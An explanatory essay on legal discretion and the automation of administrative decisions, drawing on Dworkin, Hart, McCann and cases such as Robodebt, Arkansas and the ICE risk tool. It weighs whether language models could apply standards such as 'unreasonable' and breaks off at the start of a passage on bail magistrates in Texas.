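# Preserving room for human discretion when automating legal processes

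## What discretion is and how legal decisions are automated

Discretion in law is the authority to decide by weighing considerations where the law does not fix the result mechanically. Officials and judges use it every day, such as when a caseworker judges whether a claimant had good reason to miss an appointment, a tax inspector judges whether an expense was reasonable, or an immigration officer judges whether removal would cause undue hardship. Governments have long used computer programs to calculate taxes and benefits, and they now also use them to sort applications, score risks, draft letters and, in some fields, issue decisions that no official has read. When a decision depends on a word such as "reasonable", automating it raises the question of who or what weighs the considerations.

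In a hypothetical case, a benefits office overpays a claimant €2,400 through its own mistake. The statute requires the office to recover overpayments "unless recovery would be unreasonable in the circumstances". The office's program records the claimant's income, her savings and the cause of the error, but not that she reported the mistake twice by telephone or that she spent the money caring for a dying sister. Recovery might be routine on the recorded facts. The two missing facts make it much harder to defend, because she did what an honest claimant should do and spent the money on something few people would hold against her.

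### Three senses of discretion

In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Dworkin (1967) pointed out that people say an official has "discretion" in three different situations.

Sometimes an official must use judgment to apply a standard because no one can apply it mechanically. Dworkin's example is a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order binds the sergeant, and he can get it wrong, but two conscientious sergeants might pick different men because there is no single way to measure experience. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense, and in what follows *weak discretion* means judgment in applying binding standards.

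Sometimes people use "discretion" to mean only that an official has the final say, because no one higher may review and reverse the decision. A linesman can have this kind of discretion over an offside call. Dworkin also counted this as a weak sense of discretion, but it concerns the official's rank rather than the reasoning a decision requires. An official can have the final say on a question that takes no judgment, such as whether a form arrived by Friday, and can exercise a great deal of judgment in decisions that are subject to several layers of appeal.

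Sometimes "discretion" also means that no standard set by the relevant authority binds the decision-maker on the point in question. This is called *strong discretion*. For example, a lease that gives the tenant an option to renew doesn't require the tenant either to renew or to decline.

The overpayment clause calls for judgment under standards. An official may not waive the debt because they like the claimant, or recover it because she was rude on the telephone, and she can argue that the decision is wrong, not just that she dislikes it. The official does not normally have the final say either, since a tribunal can usually reverse the decision. If the clause instead read "the office may waive recovery as it sees fit", the official would have something closer to strong discretion, though public law seldom allows strong discretion in full. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*,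 McCann (2023) gives an extreme Canadian example, a Newfoundland and Labrador statute under which a minister may refuse a fish-inspection licence without giving a reason. McCann notes that Canadian courts still deny that any public power is "absolute and untrammelled".

### Hart, Dworkin and Raz

Dworkin drew these distinctions to attack H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher central to the postwar revival of legal positivism. Positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on moral merit. Hart argued that general words have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge, which he called open texture, and that legislators cannot foresee every case. In cases at the edge, a judge faces a "choice between open alternatives". In *Judicial Preference*, Miller (2008) reads that phrase as endorsing strong discretion, as Dworkin did.

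Dworkin rejected the inference that if a question takes judgment, nothing binds the person judging. When no rule settles a case, judges turn to principles, such as that no one may profit from their own wrong, and they argue about the weight of those principles as people do who think they have a duty to get the answer right. Dworkin added in 1972 that a judge who is unsure whether the law favours the plaintiff or the defendant has no ground for concluding that it permits either result. Strong discretion does exist in places, and a judge choosing a sentence between a statutory minimum and maximum may well have it. But anyone who claims that it exists has to argue for it, and cannot assume it just because a case is hard.

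On Dworkin's account, the benefits office would wrong the claimant if it automated by replacing "unreasonable" with any savings threshold it liked, because it owes her an answer to the question in the statute. An office that assumes it may choose any threshold makes the same mistake of treating a standard that takes judgment as no standard at all. McCann rejects parts of Dworkin's vocabulary but reaches a similar conclusion through Canadian administrative law. On McCann's view, the official does not owe the claimant a particular outcome, but does owe her a decision reached by reasoning that considers the relevant factors and her circumstances.

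Dworkin may have been unfair to Hart. Reynolds (1975), in *Dworkin as Quixote*, went through law dictionaries and American judgments and found that lawyers overwhelmingly used "discretion" to mean judgment within legal principles. On that reading, the theorists Dworkin attacked had mostly meant discretion in the weak sense, and the two sides spent a decade answering arguments that neither had made. The philosopher Roger Shiner also argues that the charge of strong discretion against Hart fails. In a paper written at Harvard in November 1956, Hart treats discretion as reasoned, constrained decision-making, midway between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. Most scholars believed the paper lost until Shaw (2013), in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, described a surviving copy. Hart argues that no legal system can do without discretion, because lawmakers have imperfect information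 about the future and imperfectly understand their own aims.

That is hardly a defence of arbitrary decisions. Hart and Dworkin seem to have disagreed less about how a good judge behaves than about whether the reasons a judge uses in borderline cases are already part of the law, and whether those reasons always leave only one right answer.

Miller explains that Joseph Raz, a later positivist, thinks legal sources do leave gaps, where several outcomes are legally open and no legal reason decides between them. The judge is still not free, because moral reasons are binding and can settle the matter. Miller calls this weak discretion too, but it is a different idea from Dworkin's. Dworkin thinks the deciding reasons are part of the law, so there is no gap to fill, whereas Raz thinks they come from outside it. In the overpayment case, the official has to weigh the sister's illness on either view.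 An official who followed Dworkin would say that the illness bears on what the statute already requires, while one who followed Raz might say that the statute leaves both waiver and recovery open and that morality decides between them.

Miller himself argues that judges sometimes have no reason left to prefer one outcome over another. In *Morrison v. Thoelke*, a 1963 Florida case, one party posted an acceptance of a property contract and tried to withdraw it before it arrived. The court had to choose between a rule that made an acceptance binding when posted and one that made it binding only when received. Courts elsewhere and scholars were divided. Miller finds no further reason that could break the tie, and concludes that the judge simply had to pick. Some overpayment cases may be ties too, though the €2,400 case does not look like one. A fixed rule would do the least harm in those cases,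 because the claimant would lose nothing that the statute entitled her to.

### Rules and standards

A *rule* determines the result once someone establishes the stated facts. A *standard* names a quality, such as reasonableness, that someone must judge case by case. McCann illustrates both with Vancouver's regulation of dogs. An owner who provides the required information and payment gets a dog licence, so a program can issue it without any loss. Muzzle and security requirements apply to a dog with "a known propensity" to attack without provocation, and deciding whether a dog has that propensity requires discretion and some knowledge of dogs.

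A legislature could turn the overpayment clause into a rule, such as no recovery where the office caused the error and the claimant has savings below €1,000. Claimants could predict their results, officials would treat similar cases alike, and the program already holds every fact needed to apply the rule. But the rule would produce wrong results in both directions. A claimant with €1,200 put aside for her sister's funeral would have to repay, while one with no savings and a large salary would not. McCann treats this as a political trade-off between certainty and stability and fairness in the individual case, with constitutional rights limiting how far a legislature may go. That choice belongs to the legislature. An office that writes the same threshold into its own program and treats it as binding has made a rule that nobody authorised it to make, which administrative lawyers call fettering.

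Legislatures often leave words such as *reasonable*, *good faith* and *material* open on purpose. These words resist formalisation "because they are supposed to", according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes how to write some laws as executable code. The same work lists tax and financial regulation among the fields that suit code and constitutional interpretation among those that do not. Sorting by field is too coarse, however, because a single law can combine a rule with a standard. McCann's oldest example is Canada's Income War Tax Act of 1917, which prescribed a formula for the tax but made one of its inputs a "reasonable allowance" for depreciation, for the minister to determine. Plenty of benefit law works the same way, including the overpayment statute. A program can compute the €2,400 exactly,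 but the calculation does not determine whether the office should ask for it back.

Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) say that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that a provision requiring judgment needs a human decision-maker. The difficulty of writing "unreasonable" as a list of conditions supports the first claim. The second needs a separate argument, because this difficulty does not show that only a person could apply the word.

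German administrative law classifies judgments differently, by where they fall in a provision. A provision has conditions and a legal consequence. If the conditions hold and the authority may then choose whether to act or which measure to impose, German lawyers call that choice *Ermessen*. If a condition contains an open term, the authority must judge whether the condition holds, and the courts ordinarily make that judgment afresh. A standard example of such a term is "unreliability", for which a trader can lose permission to run a business. Courts allow the authority a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) only in certain fields, such as the marking of examinations, where they review its judgment of the condition only in part.

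In the overpayment clause, "unreasonable" is a condition, so once the official finds that recovery would be unreasonable, the clause leaves no choice about what follows. A German lawyer would therefore say that it confers no *Ermessen*, and quite possibly no margin of assessment either. Yet the official still has the same weighing to do, which Dworkin's weak sense of discretion covers but both German terms can leave out. This matters in practice because Germany's statute on automated administrative acts uses those two terms to define what a program may not decide alone.

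### Confining, structuring and checking

The distinctions so far describe discretion as a statute grants it. An agency then regulates it in ways that the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis, in a 1969 book, sorted into three kinds. *Confining* discretion means fixing its outer limits, so that officials have fewer questions to judge. *Structuring* it means controlling how officials decide within those limits, through published policies, lists of factors, findings and reasons. *Checking* it means having someone else review the result, such as a supervisor, a tribunal or a court.

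In overpayment cases, a regulation that the office never pursues debts under €50 confines discretion. Guidance structures it by telling officials to consider who caused the error, what the claimant did on noticing it and whether she still has the money. An appeal checks how officials used their discretion. Software can confine discretion with a fixed threshold in the code, structure it with a screen that will not close until the official has recorded a view on each factor, and check it by sending every tenth recovery decision to a second official.

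McCann points out that Davis was looking for the right amount of discretion, although readers tend to remember him as its enemy. Davis wrote that "when discretion shrinks too much, affirmative action is needed to recreate it". His book mentions computers only once, but its scheme is still useful here because it separates two effects that an agency can easily confuse when it buys a program. A checklist leaves the official to weigh the claimant's telephone calls, whereas a threshold makes the calls irrelevant, yet the procurement papers will probably describe both effects as "consistency".

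### What a program does in the decision

In *full automation* a program issues the decision and no person assesses the case first. In *decision support* a program supplies a score, a draft or a recommendation, and a person decides. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes the agent that makes the legal decision in full automation as a computer program. McCann disputes that description, arguing that an algorithm is never itself a site of discretion. People exercise discretion when they decide to use an algorithm, choose one, design it, prepare its inputs and act on its outputs. On either account, if the office fully automates recovery, the claimant receives a demand for €2,400 and no official has considered whether it is reasonable to send it.

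McCann illustrates decision support with a hypothetical about dog adoption. An animal charity in British Columbia collects forms from would-be owners about their homes, their previous pets and how they would care for the dog. A trained program recommends approval, rejection or further review, and highlights parts of the form. An employee reads the highlighted parts, checks the rest for anything that contradicts the recommendation, finds nothing and follows it. McCann concludes that the employee kept and exercised discretion, and that the program saved time. This conclusion depends on the employee checking the rest of the form, but an employee who skipped that step would produce the same paperwork and usually the same decisions.

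Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, a program may calculate the overpayment and leave the question of reasonableness to an official. Researchers therefore distinguish systems that suggest, offload or supersede a human judgment. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, object that these labels obscure differences between systems, since one that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. They instead classify systems by how they work, as hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose or agentic. In their review of highly cited research on public administration, 31% of papers introduced one kind of system but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions too broad for the system studied. An agency may therefore learn little about a rules engine from a finding about risk scores.

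For the overpayment case three kinds are enough to start with.

A *hand-written program* applies conditions that people wrote, such as "if the office caused the error and savings are below a set figure, waive; otherwise recover." Benefit administration is the classic use. The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) points out that government automation is often far simpler than the language models people have in mind. Someone with the code can often find out why such a program produced its result, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for a person to follow. They also warn that a rule can be easy to read and still work badly. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

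A *trained predictive model* contains no conditions that anyone wrote down as law. Developers fit it to past cases, and it returns a number, such as a 30% chance that officials would have waived a debt like this one. People can read how the inputs produce the number in a glass-box model, but not in a black-box model. In both, the number summarises what officials did in past files with similar recorded features. The forecast may be accurate and still give no weight to the sister, because no feature represents her. Such models also change which files officials look at. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, argues that predictive systems change where discretion builds up and may lead officers to favour the cases a model flags over their own reading of the situation.

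*Language models* take in and produce ordinary text, which makes them general-purpose. They become agentic when developers let them use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. A large share of the systems on the Canadian register do modest work with text, such as searching, summarising or drafting documents. In child welfare, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that practitioners who worked on the study saw value in language models that draw out important signals and the course of a case from documents, especially beside risk models that return a single prediction. If a clerk had typed "claimant rang again, says payment too high" into a notes field in the overpaid claimant's file, a hand-written program would ignore it, but a language model could find it and show it to an official, or draft a decision that took account of it.

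If nobody typed the note, neither an official who reads only the file nor any of the three kinds of program will find it. The office has to ask the claimant, whether through a caseworker, a letter with a blank box for her answer, or an agentic system that writes to her and reads the reply. Gathering the facts is therefore a separate problem from weighing them, and an office can solve one without the other. It might record the sister's illness but run a program that doesn't take it into account, or employ a thoughtful official who never hears of it.

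Weak discretion creates a design problem because it combines constraint with judgment. The standard limits the acceptable answers, but someone must still apply it to the particular case, weighing the woman's two telephone calls and her sister's death against the public's claim to its €2,400. The clause can look safe to automate because the office's choices are limited, a court can correct it, and most files may well be easy. An agency that wants the speed of a program has to decide where in the process the weighing will happen, who will have the authority and information to do it, and how the cases that need it will reach them.

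## How discretion is lost when a legal process is automated

When automation removes the judgment that a statute requires, the agency seldom intended it. The agency commissioned a program to clear a backlog, and the judgment was lost through several small choices that seemed technical to the people making them.

### From the statute to the demand letter

Suppose the benefits office hires a contractor to automate its overpayment recoveries. The contractor's programmer reaches the words "unless recovery would be unreasonable in the circumstances" and cannot code them directly, because a hand-written program needs a condition that is either true or false on the data it holds. The programmer asks the office's project manager what the words usually mean. The project manager asks an experienced caseworker, who replies that the office tends to waive the debt when it caused the error and the person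 has little saved. The programmer then writes a rule that waives the debt if the office caused the error and savings are below €1,000, and otherwise recovers it. The overpaid claimant has €1,150 in the bank, so the program recovers the debt.

The caseworker was describing a tendency, and might well have made an exception after hearing about the sister. The condition allows no exceptions. The people who chose it had no power to decide when the office waives a debt. The head of the recovery unit has that power. She approved the program after reading a test report that confirmed the program matched its specification, but nobody asked her whether the specification matched the statute.

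Next, a designer builds the online form and copies the fields of the old database so that the data will load cleanly. Those fields cover income, savings, household and the cause of the error. The form has no field for whether the claimant reported the mistake or what she did with the money. The designer doesn't think of this as a legal decision, and no lawyer sees the form. Yet the missing fields may do more lasting damage than the threshold, because even an official who later took over the file would not learn of the calls or the sister.

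The programmer also has to choose what happens when a claimant doesn't reply within the 21 days the office allows. The system could send these cases to an official, but the programmer sets them to "recover" because the overpayment is real and the project was budgeted on the assumption that most files would close without staff time. The project manager agrees by email. The statute requires the office to consider whether recovery is reasonable even if the claimant doesn't reply, but under this default the office recovers the money without considering it.

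Finally, the communications team drafts a letter demanding €2,400 from the claimant. A lawyer checks only this step, and correctly confirms the amount, the statutory reference and the time limit for an appeal. But the letter doesn't mention that recovery depends on reasonableness, so the claimant has no reason to think that her calls or her sister's illness would matter.

Some automated systems have acquired rules that were never authorised. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules which the state had never put through public notice and comment. The system ended Medicaid cover for breast cancer patients under income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. According to Calo and Citron, programmers usually introduce such rules through mistake or inattention. *Automated Decision-Making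 and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026), a review of 21 empirical studies, reports that a Polish program for sorting jobseekers into categories considered their motives for registering and their willingness to relocate, though the legislation contained neither criterion.

### Coding as interpretation

The €1,000 threshold is a bad interpretation of the statute. Such interpretive choices are easier to miss when the law looks precise. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of Italy's electoral law, traces this observation to the logician Marek Sergot and colleagues, who wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program and showed that coding a statute exposes its hidden imprecision. It also recounts a case from New South Wales, where the law on counting votes left unclear which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won seats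 at the same count. The prose of the official specification contradicted its own pseudocode, the outline from which programmers work. The certified software followed the defective reading and changed the outcome of a council election. Certification evidently did not protect against the error, just as the test report does not protect the overpaid claimant.

In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, which are about as plain as legal rules get. Each programmer received the sensor readings from a car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route, and worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and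 had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification that both a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports a maximum of more than 500 tickets for a single trip, on a route where at most two police cars waited on any given day.

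A speed limit sets a number but leaves open what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. A sensor takes readings continuously, so a programmer has to decide whether a minute above the limit is one violation or dozens, and whether a longer violation is more serious. The programmer also has to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Officers commonly ignore the first five or ten miles an hour over the limit, and on hilly stretches a test car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when researchers asked programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would do so if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

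The full range overstates how much programmers diverge on the same task, because the groups had different instructions. But real contractors also have to choose between the letter of the law and its intent, often without instructions. Another fair objection is that the programmers were students with no legal training.

Even experienced coders can translate the same legal provisions into different rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders translated provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, a formal notation for duties, permissions and the exceptions that defeat them. When they worked independently, exact agreement ranged from 0% to 10% for the terms they defined and was 0% for the rules. Counting different wordings with the same meaning as a match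 raised agreement to about half of the terms, but only 3% of the rules. In a second phase, the coders agreed on a shared vocabulary before writing their rules. Three people are a very small sample, and differently written rules can still give the same answer in most cases, so these percentages don't measure how often the outcomes would differ.

People who translate law into code may not notice that they are making choices. In an experiment reported in *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues), most of the law and computer science students felt confident in their literal encodings and thought the code could serve as a legal advice tool. Burdon and colleagues (2024) argue that it helps to read a provision as a computer scientist, a lawyer and a regulator would in turn, because each reading exposes different choices.

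Shay and colleagues concluded that outsourcing these decisions to a third party is risky and that someone with rule-making authority should make them. That could work well for a speed limit, because a legislature can declare that one continuous stretch of speeding is one offence and that three miles an hour over the limit doesn't count, and a program can then apply both decisions exactly. It works much less well for "unreasonable", because even a carefully drafted list of everything that makes recovery unreasonable would turn the standard into a rule, and only the legislature may do that.

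### From front-line officials to system designers

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described caseworkers, police officers and others who apply general policies to particular people as "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that much of what government does depends on their judgment. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, claimed in 2002 that computers were shifting that judgment away from these workers. In Putri and Syahrina's summary, officials in a "screen-level" bureaucracy still decide, but a computer system heavily constrains their choices. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, a program makes most of the decisions, and discretion passes to the people who design the system and code its rules.

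Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), a comparison of several national legal systems, describes the same movement as a change in timing, which she calls the anticipation of discretion. To automate a hospital waiting list, an authority has to set the relative weights of age, severity of condition and other factors before it knows who the patients are. Previously, a doctor or administrator balanced those factors at the end of the process.

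In her other example, a town asks a private company for software to optimise its bus network. Someone has to decide whether the software should favour short journeys, low costs or wide coverage, and moving a stop by 900 metres may improve the network as a whole while leaving some residents worse off. If the town accepts the single plan it receives, a technician has made a political choice, possibly without realising it. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town ask for several plans with different weightings and choose among them itself.

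Automation seems to reduce the amount of weak discretion, not just move it to someone else. Suppose Dworkin's sergeant, who had to pick his five most experienced men, instead had to write a formula a year earlier that picked the men for every future patrol from a personnel table. He would still use judgment about what experience is, but he would not be judging any actual soldier, and a man whose experience did not appear in the table would have no chance of being picked. Similarly, the programmer who chose €1,000 has gained the power to make rules for thousands of claimants, but nobody can now consider an individual claimant's circumstances.

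Hartzog and colleagues make a similar point about traffic law. A driver who speeds to get someone to hospital may have a defence of necessity. An officer can hear that explanation at the roadside, but the designer of an automated system has to foresee the situation and find a sensor that would detect it.

### Arkansas, Robodebt and immigration detention

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people at home and judged how many hours of care they needed. The state's Department of Human Services then had an algorithm set the hours, hoping to save money. Nurses could no longer correct for a question that fitted a patient badly. In one case that Calo and Citron describe, the system reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". A nurse would presumably have realised that the patient had no foot problems only because of the amputation.

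Nearly half of the recipients were worse off under the new system, and it left some severely disabled people without access to food, a toilet or medicine for hours. Recipients sued. Officials conceded that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners admitted in court that they had missed errors that the recipients' side found, often because they lacked the expertise. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the recipients had shown that the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. The court did not decide whether the hours the algorithm assigned were right.

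Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a different kind of judgment, about whether a person's income records showed a debt. Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual totals. Before the scheme began in 2015, a compliance officer who found a mismatch between the two could ask the person or the employer for payslips and decide from them whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, if the person did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned in every fortnight. The online version that followed in 2016 could raise a debt before any officer had reviewed the case.

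Suppose a person earned A$26,000 between January and June, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits from July to December. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Deciding whether a debt exists is largely arithmetic under a rule and involves little of the weighing that "unreasonable" calls for. But an official still had to judge whether the evidence proved the debt, and the scheme replaced that judgment with an assumption that income was earned evenly. A claimant who didn't reply faced much the same consequence as in the imagined benefits office, where silence also leads straight to recovery.

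The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. Officials still presented the proposal to ministers as needing no change in the law. In 2019, in the *Amato* case, the government conceded that a debt based on averaged income was invalid. The judge who approved a class settlement in 2021 recorded that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

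In the American detention case, an official stayed involved throughout. US immigration law allows Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to release many of the people it arrests while their cases proceed, and requires an officer to consider whether each person is dangerous or likely to flee. From 2013, ICE officers used a program, the Risk Classification Assessment, which scored both risks and could recommend detention or release. In 2017 ICE altered the program so that it could no longer recommend release, although officers kept their legal power to release people.

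Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the government had classed as low risk, according to the federal court decision in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020). From June 2017 to September 2019, it released about 3%. The court found it likely that the office had adopted a policy of detaining almost everyone instead of making the individual assessments the law required, and it granted a preliminary injunction.

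The altered program can't account for all of that drop. A new administration had taken office in January 2017 and wanted more detention, and officers who knew this might have stopped releasing people regardless of what the program displayed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output too readily, may have added to the effect. The case is still instructive because ICE changed its own tool, and the change involved no threshold or missing field. An agency has authority over its own software, but that doesn't necessarily allow it to use the software to stop exercising a discretion that the law requires it to exercise, which would be fettering.

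### How the loss varies between sectors

Three notorious failures are a poor guide to what usually happens. Putri and Syahrina searched a large academic database for empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025 and sorted the 21 they kept by sector. They coded discretion as curtailed if a study described officials losing the ability to depart from a program's output, enabled if the program supported their decisions, and continuing if officials carried on much as before.

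| Sector | Studies | Usual role of the program | Effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and public health | 13 | Suggests a decision | Curtailed |
| Employment services | 4 | Decides unless an official intervenes | Curtailed most strongly |
| Permits, licences and inspection | 2 | Suggests a decision | Enabled, partly curtailed |
| Policing and security | 1 | Supplies information | Continues |
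| Courts | 1 | Suggests a decision | Enabled, partly curtailed |

Putri and Syahrina attribute the pattern to how far each sector had standardised its decisions before automation. Employment services already sorted people into categories, so a program could take over the sorting. At the Swedish employment service, officials formally made the final decision but had little freedom to depart from the program, and described themselves as "operators of the system". In Poland, caseworkers could override the program's category but did so in fewer than 4% of cases.

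That explanation does not easily fit Portugal, where employment counsellors did the same sort of work but kept most of their discretion. Their program relied on data from 2009 and 2010 and was poorly integrated into the service, and some counsellors used its results only to justify a decision or satisfy a requirement. The quality of a program, and how firmly managers expect staff to follow it, may matter as much as the sector. In Estonia, automating the unemployment insurance fund's decisions on claims took no lawful discretion from anyone, because the law is so strict that it leaves nothing to interpret.

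The lower rows of the table rest on very little evidence. The entry for policing comes from one study of Dutch national security advisers, who treated the program's output as non-binding, and Putri and Syahrina also list that study under welfare. The entry for courts comes from a Dutch program that helped paralegals prepare cases for judges. Discretion counts as "enabled" there because judges kept the final decision and could disregard the drafts. That label seems doubtful, since paralegals correctly identified the judges' decisions 67% of the time without the program and only 48% of the time with it. Ten of the 21 studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands. A single label for a whole sector can also mislead. The table presents welfare as a field in which programs only suggest decisions, although Robodebt is one of its cases.

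The individual welfare studies are more informative about where discretion goes. Some of it moves to people who may not realize they have it. In Britain's Universal Credit, for example, employers, landlords and tax authorities send in data that automatically affects a person's payment. Some of it stays with caseworkers, who hide it. In an American child welfare agency that used a scoring algorithm called CANS, 80% of practitioners reported that it contradicted their expertise, and some caseworkers entered false scores to raise the payments to foster families. They were still judging what a family needed, but no supervisor or court could review that judgment because it was hidden in the scores.

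Elsewhere, the program handles most cases and officials keep their discretion for unusual ones, such as those involving conflicting records, missing data or appeals. This is probably the most hopeful arrangement in the review, and it may well suit an office with thousands of routine overpayments. But it would not necessarily help the overpaid claimant. Her records don't conflict and her form is complete, so the program would process her case as routine.

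## Whether judgment bound by standards needs a person

The overpaid claimant loses because nobody wrote a condition that covers her circumstances. The office could give the question of reasonableness back to an official, or it could look for a better program, such as a language model that reads her whole file and applies the words of the statute. To choose, the office has to ask whether a program can weigh the circumstances well enough, and whether anything other than a person may hold the authority to do so. Experiments can help answer the first question, but they can't settle the second, which is a matter of law and political morality.

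### Unforeseen facts and individual assessment

The argument for a person begins with Hart's point that lawmakers cannot foresee every case. McCann argues that a legislature that knows this grants discretion deliberately, and may hope that rules will emerge from officials' experience. Nobody drafting the overpayment clause would have thought to list a claimant who spent the money caring for her dying sister, but the phrase "unreasonable in the circumstances" made it unnecessary to list such cases.

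This is a strong argument against thresholds, but a weaker one for requiring a person to decide. It shows that the weighing should happen after the facts are known. An official can do that, but a language model that reads the claimant's letter on the day it arrives might be able to do it too.

Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) bases the case for a human decision-maker on individual justice, which requires an office to assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from other people's cases. Predictive models generalise by design. Suppose a model shows, correctly, that 95 out of 100 claimants with €1,150 in savings can repay without hardship. The claimant can still object that the office has learned only about people like her. Adding more features makes the comparison group smaller, but the model still compares her with a group. Binns, a computer scientist,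 accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency, since officials who assess every case afresh may treat similar people differently.

Officials generalise too. A caseworker who has handled a thousand overpayments will compare the next one with them, and would be a worse caseworker otherwise. So individual assessment probably can't mean reasoning without comparison. A more modest requirement is that the decision-maker consider what the claimant says about herself and be willing to let it change the result. McCann reports a similar test from Canadian law on closed minds, which is whether any submissions to the decision-maker "would be futile". A threshold in the code fails that test, and so does an official who has already made up his mind. Whether a language model fails it depends on how its answers change when the claimant's story changes.

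### Is a program's output either fixed or random?

McCann raises an objection that would apply to every kind of program, even one whose decisions nobody could tell apart from those of a group of officials. To imitate the officials' range of decisions, McCann argues, an algorithm must either follow deterministic instructions or include some randomness, and neither is discretion, however accurate the results. An office that relies on instructions settled in advance has fettered its discretion, while one that relies on randomness breaches its duty not to decide arbitrarily.

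The argument succeeds against the €1,000 threshold, because someone chose the figure before the claimant applied and nothing she says can change it. It is less secure against a language model. McCann's description is right about the mechanics. Once training ends, the model is a fixed mathematical function that turns a text into probabilities for the next word, and the software around it either takes the most likely word each time or picks partly at random among the likely ones.

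But a result can be "fixed in advance" without anyone having chosen it. The programmer who wrote the threshold decided what should happen to people with €1,150, whereas nobody who built a language model decided what should happen to a woman who rang twice and nursed her sister, and the model's answer may well change if her letter does. Fettering is unlawful because it prevents relevant circumstances from affecting the decision. An official's brain may be deterministic, and nobody would call that fettering. Likewise, a fixed function whose output depends on the relevant circumstances in the right way doesn't have that defect, even though it would return the same answer to the same letter every time.

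The objection from randomness depends on whether the randomness affects the result. In an experiment in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the same result in all 25 runs of each version of a case at its default randomness setting. Other models have been much less consistent. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which leading models of the time often gave different answers to identical legal questions, even with the randomness set to zero. Some models did so on up to half of the questions. If the claimant's debt depended on which run she got, the decision would be arbitrary in McCann's sense.

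An office can check for both problems. It can submit the claimant's file to the model with and without the telephone calls and the sister's illness, and see whether the answer ever changes. It can also submit the same file a hundred times and see whether the answer stays the same. A model that passed both tests would escape the dilemma as McCann states it, though it might still give the calls too much or too little weight.

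Other parts of McCann's argument still hold. McCann points out that variation in a program's output does not come from anyone rethinking the criteria. An official who decides the sister's case may realise that she has been too strict about savings, and decide the next case differently. A deployed model with the same instructions does not change until somebody alters it, so somebody has to keep reviewing cases and asking whether the criteria are right.

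McCann also argues that a decision to use public power against someone needs the commitment of a person who can feel what is at stake. As McCann puts it, "an algorithm does not cry; an algorithm does not die." The designers and buyers of a program interpret the law but never meet the people affected, while the front-line workers who do meet them may feel that the program made the decision.

Commitment could matter because people who feel the stakes decide more carefully. The evidence for this factual claim is mixed. The immigration officers in New York released about 3% of low-risk detainees, even though they kept their power to release people throughout. Commitment could instead matter for its own sake, because a state should not take money from someone unless a person is prepared to stand behind that particular decision. Evidence about accuracy can neither refute nor establish this view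 of legitimacy. Someone who rejects it might be satisfied if the head of the recovery unit answered for the program as a whole.

### Inconsistent judges and better machine decisions

The comparison so far has been between a program and a conscientious official, but the case for automation starts from how officials and judges actually decide.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates there either release an arrested person on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or demand a secured bond, which is backed by money. In misdemeanour cases, they may demand a secured bond only if they find "clear and convincing evidence" that the person may flee or endanger the public. This is a standard, and applying it calls for weak discretion. The 21 magistrates in the data decided 22,361 cases from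 2020 to 2025 and granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them.

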